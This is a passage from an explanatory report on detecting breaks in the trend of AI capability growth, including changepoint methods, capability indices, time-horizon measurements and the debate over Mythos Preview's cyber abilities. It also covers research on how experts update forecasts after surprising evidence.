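The model could also be a one-off, such as an unusually large training run that the developer can't follow up. Say the team gives this 5% as well, with the same 6-month scatter. If the team again knows the 7-month lead exactly, it should put 27% on a break, 27% on a one-off and 46% on ordinary scatter. The first result is equally likely under a break and a one-off, so the team needs the next comparable model's result to tell them apart. Suppose a break would put that model about 7 months ahead again, with the usual scatter. If it lands 7 months ahead, the probability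 of a break rises to about 95%. If it is only 1 month ahead, the probability falls to about 2%.

### Updating as more models arrive

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) turns this kind of calculation into a procedure that can be repeated after every observation. It tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change, and assigns a probability to each possible value. Suppose eight models have followed the current trend. When the ninth arrives, either the old run continues or a new one starts. The chance of a new start is called the hazard rate and corresponds to the 5% prior. The procedure multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the new result given that run length, then rescales the products to add up to one.

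Forecasts average over all the possible run lengths, so nobody has to declare a break on a particular day, and later results can restore confidence in the old trend. Adams and MacKay tested the procedure on series such as daily stock returns, which have hundreds of points. Because frontier models add only a handful of points a year, the answer depends for a long time on the hazard rate and scatter that the user initially chose.

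Nassar and colleagues (2010) reduced the procedure to a rule that a person could work out by hand:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate), where α = (1 + Ωr) ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the expected run length and Ω is the probability that the result comes from a new process. If Ω is zero, the rule is an ordinary average, and a ninth result gets a weight of one ninth. If Ω is one, α is one and the old data get no weight. With eight earlier models and a 36% chance of a break, α is 0.43. A team that had expected no lead should now expect the next model to be about 3 months ahead, compared with 0.8 months under an ordinary average.

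The weight should then fall again. After a result with a 90% chance of marking a break, the weight α is 0.91. If the next two results look normal, each with a 5% chance of marking another break, their weights are 0.39 and 0.31. Each early result deserves a lot of weight because the new trend has little data behind it, and later results deserve less as data accumulates. A team that always uses the same weight will adjust too slowly after a break and overreact in quiet periods. People in the experiments of Nassar and colleagues roughly followed this rule, though some reacted too much and others too little. Economic forecasters face the same problem when they decide how much old data to keep.

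### Anthropic's capability index

None of this works without a way to place models on one scale. Anthropic adapted an index from Epoch AI, using a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method treats each benchmark score as the result of a contest between a model and a test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once, so the models don't all need to have been tested on the same benchmarks.

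Anthropic's fit in April 2026 covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Staff kept only the Anthropic models that had set a new high, drew one straight line through the earlier ones and another through the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier slope. They tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio was lowest, at 1.86, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and highest, at 4.3, with the break at Opus 4.6, where growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

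The higher ratio compares the pace of progress over two months with the pace over years. On the old trend, the index rises about 2.6 points in two months. If the index overstated Mythos Preview's capability by just 2 points, the ratio would be about 1.8 even with no change of pace. The late slope would also have been a third lower if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars. This procedure shows how much the result depends on the choice of existing benchmarks, but it can't account for hard tests that nobody has built. Staff also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release date, to learn whether every new model looks like a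 break when it first appears. The upward bend remained in Anthropic's checks, but its size varied a lot with data and method, and the company wrote that it did not know whether the faster growth would continue.

Acceleration can appear as a kink in a straight line or as a smooth curve. Epoch AI considers both in its analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, including quadratic and exponential curves. It chooses between a straight line and a line with one kink using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. A kink adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With nine models, the kinked line does better on this criterion only if it makes the observed scores more than nine times as probable as the straight line does. If growth has instead been speeding up gradually, no single model marks the change, and evaluators have been using too low a baseline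 for some time.

### Scales without equal units

A slope ratio is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index. On a benchmark where a equals 1, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 88% to 95% because of the curve the index's designers chose. Another reasonable curve could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them, and so change the ratio. The mix of benchmarks can also change the ratio, and Anthropic names this mix as the greatest uncertainty in its method. If researchers add tests that happen to suit the newest models, the index can bend upwards even though the pace of progress hasn't changed.

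Time horizons have familiar units, but they raise the same difficulty. METR estimated the 50% time horizon at about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The increase in hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, yet it amounted to 1.3 doublings, which is good but not extraordinary. METR sensibly uses doublings because they have fitted its data well, but that fit doesn't prove that each doubling represents an equal advance.

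Converting index scores into time horizons is riskier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap suggests that nobody should translate a jump in index points into weeks of human labour. The benchmarks may still be accurate for benchmark tasks, since real work is messier.

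Pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, looks more like a physical measurement. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, after OpenAI had published its own. Kaplan values loss for forecasting a model's strength after that first stage. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a team that watched only loss could miss a break that began there.

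### Time horizons near the end of the scale

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had trouble establishing the baseline trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 and requiring 80% success. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

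Revising the doubling time alone changes how surprising a result looks. Suppose a new model comes four months after the last and manages tasks four times as long, which is two doublings. At the November estimate of 8 months per doubling, that progress should have taken 16 months, so the model is 12 months ahead of schedule. At the February estimate of 4.7 months, it should have taken 9.4 months, so the model is 5.4 months ahead.

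AISI checked that its estimate of 4.7 months did not depend on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks were a weaker point, because only six took human experts eight hours or more. Few experts had attempted those six, so some of the times were estimates. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. The longest task in the set was 12 hours, so AISI had evidence that the models' horizons were long but almost none about how long.

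METR reached a similar limit. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With that result, it added a notice to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31.

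AISI estimates that the trend on METR's software tasks doubles every 4.2 months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that trend reaches about 17 hours two months later, so METR's "at least 16" is what one would expect with no break. But the interval around METR's estimate runs from below Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 2.2 doublings above it, or about nine months of progress. The measurement is consistent with a disappointing model, a normal one or a very large jump, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely a break is.

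### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Within weeks, the question of whether the trend had broken became a public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

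An interval that wide corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 months, the same as the measurement error in the invented example. If the example's assumptions are about right, Epoch AI's result is good evidence that this model was unusually strong, but only modest evidence of a lasting break in cyber capability.

Part of the dispute arose because people were using one name for different versions of a model. Outside testers had worked with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved during training, before Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. The early checkpoint was indeed close to GPT-5.5. METR also measured its time horizon on an early version.

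The difference was large enough to overturn one of April's reassuring findings. Anthropic had cited a failed attack on simulated industrial controls as a sign that the model's improvement was limited. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint on its own industrial simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. The checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators who test one version of a model and apply the result to every version can miss a jump that comes without a new release.

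Saturated tests also hid the gap between the two models, because scores on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them were already close to the maximum. That maximum may be below 100%, since some tasks have faulty descriptions or no solution. Epoch AI therefore set the effective ceiling at 95% for one benchmark and at 65% for ExploitGym, whose tasks require a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The gap became clear on newer tests where scores could still rise, such as ExploitGym.

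The amount of text a model may process also affects the comparison. AISI calculates its time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces in which a model reads and writes text. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates the abilities of the newest models, which gain most from extra tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its network simulations and finds that performance is probably still rising at that point. The ranking of models can also depend on whether they are compared at equal tokens or equal cost. *How good is Mythos?* notes that GPT-5.5 cost about a quarter or a fifth as much per token as Mythos, so an attacker with a fixed budget could give it four or five times as many tokens.

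Small samples also leave room for disagreement. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger has to come from many tests together, which is a good reason to use an index despite its faults.

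Epoch AI's most useful step was to separate finding security flaws from exploiting them. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but was less sure about its advance in finding them. Reports of high- or critical-severity flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase alone doesn't prove a break in the trend, because Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. If organisations spent about 3.6 times as much on the search and found the same number of flaws per dollar, they would report the same 262% increase without a better model.

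Some evidence suggests older models could have found many of these flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even small, freely available models recognised several of the examples Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and has few flaws left to find, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary software. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves scarce human time.

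The sceptics were right that some early comparisons showed little difference, and that the surge in reported flaws did not measure the model alone. Their argument from the absence of a catastrophe is weaker, because Anthropic had kept the April checkpoint from the public and GPT-5.5 was less able to build attacks than that checkpoint. Epoch AI thinks wide release would probably have forced defenders to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better on cyber tests. On one benchmark of complete attacks it scored 36.7%, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

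### What later models showed

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which provided the first new point on the company's own index. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so those gaps equal about one month and five months of progress.

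In the invented example, a follow-up model that was 1 month ahead reduced the chance of a break to 2%. Opus 4.7 resembles that follow-up, but the calculation requires a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 came from a less capable line and did not advance the frontier, so Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. Anthropic's staff had also been using Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks, so there was little time for it to speed up work on Opus 4.7. The result was good evidence that Anthropic's whole range had not leapt forward, but weak evidence about its next top model.

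By autumn there were enough models for a better test. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An unchanged pace (1.0) is well outside that interval, although the interval does not account for the choice of method. METR found a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

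METR dates the break to October 2025, before Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold then, a model released six months later should be about 5.4 months ahead of the old trend, and Mythos Preview was about 5 months ahead. On this reading, it was an ordinary model on a new trend that nobody had yet recognised. But Opus 4.6, released in February, still fitted the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in November and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well, while a jump alone did not. The two accounts differ on what happened in April, but both include a lasting increase in pace.

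The break may not have been new to the industry. After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have had a single break of about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The 2024 break coincided with reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. That explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's tentative view that AI caused most of the current acceleration, unless the causes changed during 2026. The difference matters for a threat assessment because a training method that gives a one-time gain raises the baseline once, while faster research by AI could raise it again.

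Scores from later in the year support the faster trend. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model in early December, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index. Mythos Preview, which came out seven months earlier, scored roughly 161 on the April graph. The index therefore rose at about 31 points a year, more than twice the old rate of 13.6, provided that Anthropic did not rescale it in between.

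Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Having so many scores makes an index steadier, but these came from the company whose model was being assessed.

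Lifland also reports that Anthropic has an internal model at 186.3, about 7 points above Fable 5.2. Seven points was six months of progress on the trend Anthropic used in April. A commenter on Lifland's post calculated that the pace between the two most recent Opus models would have produced a score of about 185 by mid-November, and called the new score on trend.

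## Do experts change their estimates too little or too much after a break?

Experts tend to change their estimates too little when the evidence for a change is strong or when they start from an old figure, and too much when the evidence is weak or noisy. The form of the question also affects which error they make, and the average of several experts' estimates can err in the opposite direction from the individual estimates. Much of the research uses laboratory tasks, where researchers can work out the right answer with Bayes' rule. Forecasts of epidemics and of AI progress are messier, but closer to what evaluators do.

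### The pull of an old number

Anchoring is the simplest reason to expect experts to change their estimates too little. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges chose a sentence after considering a prosecutor's demand. A computer science student played the prosecutor, so the demand carried no expert authority. For the same crime, judges who considered a 34-month demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a 12-month demand.

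Researchers often summarise such results with an anchoring index, which is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors. An index of 0% means the anchor had no effect, and 100% means the answers moved one for one with it. For these judges it is roughly 8 ÷ 22, or 36%.

In the experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals moved their sentences towards a demand even when they knew it was random, and even when they had thrown the dice themselves. It is therefore unlikely that the judges were influenced by a student's demand because they thought it contained information about the case.

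*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for professional estate agents in a price estimation task. Part of that effect may be sensible, because a list price usually reflects something about the house. An old threat estimate is more like a list price than a dice roll. In the water-utility example, the 2% on the form contained information about model A, so it is harder for a reviewer to notice that it contains almost none about model B.

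If the judges' index applied to that form, two reviewers with the same evidence about B would differ by about 10 percentage points when one form showed 2% and the other 30%. Nobody has shown that the index applies to probabilities of harm as well as to prison sentences. But even a much smaller effect could change a decision if a company restricts a model when its estimated risk reaches, say, 5%.

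Anchoring can also make estimates too high. A reviewer who hears a dramatic claim about a new model before seeing any tests may keep their estimate too close to that claim. A research synthesis summarised by Palo Alto University suggests that anchoring in legal decisions weakens when people see several prominent numbers.

### Judging whether anything has changed

Even without an old number in front of them, people have trouble judging whether a process has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this with University of Chicago students, who watched a computer draw red and blue balls. The computer started with a mostly red bin and could permanently switch to a mostly blue one at any point. The students knew what was in both bins and how likely a switch was on each draw.

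Those two facts should greatly affect the answer. Suppose one bin is 60% red and the other 40% red, with a 5% chance of a switch before each draw. If the first two balls are blue, the probability that the computer has switched is only 17%. With bins that are 90% and 10% red and a 10% chance of a switch, the probability after the same two balls is 92%. Someone who answers 60% both times overreacts in the first setting and underreacts in the second. Massey and Wu predicted such errors because they expected people to focus mainly on the balls and give too little weight to the setting that produced them, a tendency they call system neglect.

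In the first experiment, 40 students judged sequences of ten balls in 12 settings. By the researchers' measure, the students underreacted to blue balls in 11 settings, most strongly where the bins differed most and switches were most common.

The second experiment, with 32 students, matched sequences from very different settings so that the right answers were nearly the same. For example, the probability of a switch is about 41% both for three reds followed by three blues in a stable, noisy setting and for red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, clear one, although only the first sequence looks like a switch. The students tended to overestimate the chance of a switch in stable, noisy settings and to underestimate it in unstable, clear ones.

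In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. The best strategy is to start predicting blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy setting, students first did so when the true probability of a switch was on average 11%. In the most unstable and clear setting, they waited until it was 90%. The 90% figure somewhat overstates the students' error, but the 11% figure does not. A single blue ball at the start of the unstable setting raises the probability for the next draw from 20% to about 75%, so even a perfect reasoner would rarely switch at a figure near 50%.

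System neglect explains which conditions make underreaction or overreaction more likely, but not which error is more common overall. The students in the first experiment mostly underreacted, while those in the third changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

Practice helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), each of 240 students stayed in a single setting for 20 sequences and was told the truth after every one. The pattern weakened only modestly, with significant improvement in some settings with clear signals and none in others. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* reports the same pattern for people who forecast from a time series, a task closer to reading a graph of model scores. Their forecasts suffered more in stable settings, where they overreacted.

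Breaks in AI progress appear to be fairly rare, and any one model's lead over the trend is uncertain. These conditions resemble the stable, noisy setting, so evaluators should worry more about overreacting to the first surprising model. Once several more models have confirmed a new trend, the evidence is much clearer and underreaction becomes the greater danger, so the same team could easily make both errors within a year.

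### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The strength of evidence affects how people react to it even when nothing is changing. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two equally likely decks and asked which deck it came from. If spades make up 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple one, drawing a spade means there is a 55% probability that the deck is green. The researchers varied the mix so that some cards were almost uninformative and others were nearly conclusive.

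Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people overreacted to cards that justified a probability below about 64% and underreacted to cards above that point. People treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. A simple curve fits the averages well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By this formula, people say about 56% when a card justifies 55%, and about 83% when one justifies 90%.

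The same formula can be applied to the invented model that was 7 months ahead of its trend. If the lead is known exactly, the probability of a break should rise from 5% to 36%, but someone who followed the curve would raise it only to 22%. With realistic measurement error, the evidence is close to the strength at which people react correctly on average. This extrapolation is rough because the experiments used starting probabilities between 25% and 50%, and individuals varied widely around the average.

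Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people usually know which way to change their estimates but are unsure how much. Someone with no idea how strong the evidence is would make the same moderate adjustment every time, which is too large when the evidence is weak and too small when it is strong. Most people have some idea of the strength, so they make the same errors to a lesser degree.

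The pattern also appeared in more natural settings. Basketball fans overestimated how much a basket in the first quarter changed a team's chances of winning, and underestimated the effect of one in the fourth. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, imply probabilities for the index's future level. These probabilities moved too much when the outcome was months away. In the last two weeks, when each day's news is more informative, they moved by about the right amount or too little.

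The market study relied on a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, the squared changes in them should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). Suppose a team's estimate of a threat goes from 10% to 40%, back to 10%, up to 40% and back to 10%. The squared changes add up to 0.36, but the team's uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such series could be bad luck, but a team whose estimates regularly move like this is overreacting, and it can find that out without waiting for harm to occur.

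The rule about weak and strong evidence has exceptions. It assumes that people notice the evidence and know which way it points, but they may ignore very weak evidence. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, find that people who neglect several features of a situation at once can overreact to both weak and strong signals.

The type of question can also reverse the error. Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* describes experiments by Fan, Liang and Peng in which people saw the same signals but answered different questions. They underreacted when inferring the hidden state behind the signals and overreacted when forecasting outcomes that depended on that state. For an evaluator, "Has the pace of progress changed?" is a question about a hidden state, and "What will the next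 model score?" is a forecast. A team could therefore be slow to accept that a trend has broken and still expect too much of the next model. This fits the behaviour of the Chicago students, who were too cautious when judging the probability of a switch but too quick to change when predicting the next ball.

### How a panel can lag when its members overreact

Professional economic forecasters do this work for a living, and decades of their predictions are on record. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a way to check whether they move far enough. The method compares each revision of a forecast with the error that remains afterwards:

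actual outcome − new forecast = constant + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + chance error

If β is zero, the revision doesn't predict the remaining error. A positive β means that forecasters revised too little, since outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, and a negative β means that they revised too much. For the average forecast of US inflation, β was about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by 1 point, actual inflation typically turned out 1.2 points above the new forecast, so forecasters had made less than half of the revision needed.

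Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the test to 22 series of forecasts from two surveys, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, though only 9 of those results were significant at the 5% level. Individual forecasters overreacted in 14 of the 22.

Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because they have different information. Suppose 40 forecasters all expect inflation of 2%, and it turns out to be 4%. Each sees a different noisy indicator, good enough to justify moving a quarter of the way towards it. The indicators average about 4%, because their errors largely cancel. If everyone used their indicator correctly, the average forecast would rise to 2.5%. If everyone reacted 50% too strongly, which is roughly the size of the effect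 that Bordalo and colleagues estimate, it would rise to 2.75%. Each forecaster would have trusted their own indicator too much, yet the average would still be 1.25 points too low, because each used only one indicator. Someone who saw all 40 would forecast close to 4%.

Economists dispute how common individual overreaction is. Fuhrer examined individual answers to one of the same surveys and two others, and found that respondents significantly underreact to new information. Bordalo and colleagues also found individual underreaction for unemployment and short-term interest rates. The evidence that average forecasts adjust too slowly is stronger, at least for economic quantities such as output and inflation. For some long-term interest rates, the average forecast showed little overreaction or underreaction.

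Members of a team assessing a new model may hold different evidence. One has watched the model attack a network, another has interviewed research staff, and a third has seen only benchmark scores. If they average their estimates without sharing what they know, the result will probably move too little, even if each of them tends to overreact. Averaging won't correct a shared overreaction when everyone has read the same striking announcement.

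### Experts' ranges early in the COVID-19 pandemic

A forecaster can also misjudge how far off an estimate might be. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts in April 2020, nearly all between 7 and 16 April. The group included epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. They answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, and for each gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

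| Question | Experts' median | Later estimate | Experts' ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% |

The experts' ranges were too narrow. On average, 1.8 of an expert's four ranges contained the answer, compared with the three expected from well-calibrated ranges. The experts underestimated the number of British deaths but overestimated how deadly the virus was worldwide, so general optimism doesn't explain their mistakes.

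Expertise still helped. The ranges given by 2,086 members of the public contained the answer only 8% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. For the quarter who did best on a numeracy test, the figure was 10% to 27%.

The experts volunteered through social media and may not represent the scientists who advised the government. The four results are also not fully independent, because Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections from the number of deaths and the fatality rate. But that doesn't explain why fewer than half of the experts' ranges contained the answer on three of the four questions.

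Forecasters made the opposite error in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published predictions in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case predictions were still higher than the actual number. An evaluator therefore can't correct expert judgment about a new threat simply by raising every estimate.

### How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

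Forecasts of AI progress for 2025 were better calibrated. Epoch AI checked the predictions of 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had no experience in the field or less than five years, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
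|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

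The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and somewhat too high on a third. Its largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Two of the larger underestimates therefore concerned harms that threat assessments cover.

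Some respondents also gave ranges that they said had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained it 70% of the time for Cybench, 77% to 87% for the other benchmarks, and 58% for revenue. That is much better than the COVID-19 experts did, but the task was easier because benchmark scores in 2025 mostly continued a trend that had begun the year before. Good calibration that year is therefore weak evidence of calibration after a break.

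Forecasts of scores on the FrontierMath benchmark provide a small test of how forecasters respond to a jump. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Before o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% too high. Forecasters overreacted slightly, but their new estimate was much closer than the old one. Part of the overshoot may have come from the 25% figure, which OpenAI reported itself. o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests.

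A panel with more senior members did worse on a similar question. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts how AI would score on the hardest problems in a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the score exaggerates the surprise. But the experts had expected that level to take five years.

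The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, beginning 13 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, that was nearly nine tenths of the rise the experts expected, with more than seven months of the year left.

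Anthropic released stronger models in June and November, so the forecast of 3.4 hours was very probably too low. It was not yet wrong on May 8, and most respondents had probably answered before METR published. But it implies one doubling about every seven months from the survey's opening, the same pace as the six-year trend for software tasks. At AISI's estimate of 4.2 months per doubling, the forecast would have been about 6 hours.

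The experts' longer forecast was even more cautious. Their median date for a model that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Starting from the experts' median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, even the old seven-month doubling time would lead to eight hours by about September 2027. The experts' two medians together imply that each doubling would take more than two years. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but they were not simply extending the trend.

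Longer-term forecasts changed modestly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of these respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

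The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100, was 2050. To meet the survey's definition, a system must outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The institute gives no previous median for this question, so we can't tell from the date alone whether the experts' timelines had shortened.

Experts may be right to change a forecast for 2040 only slightly. Nine months of fast progress are strong evidence about the next model but much weaker evidence about society in 14 years, which also depends on regulation, investment and how quickly businesses adopt the technology. This is a weaker defense of the forecasts for 2026, because experts made them that same year, about a quantity with a well-known trend.

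## When does expertise carry over to unfamiliar conditions, and can training help?

An expert's quick impression deserves trust only if the expert has had a chance to learn from similar situations. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions. The situation must offer reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had spent much of his career studying people whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a similar consensus among researchers since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

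Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders get plenty of practice but have no reliable cues to learn, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

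Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he gave patients the disease he had predicted, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether they have met the conditions for reliable expert judgment. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. Ten saturated benchmarks that agree could have this effect on an evaluator.

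Most professionals are expert in only some parts of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Professionals and the people who consult them find it hard to tell where the skill ends. After a capability jump, it is therefore useful to ask which of an evaluator's judgments to trust.

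### How experts choose without comparing options

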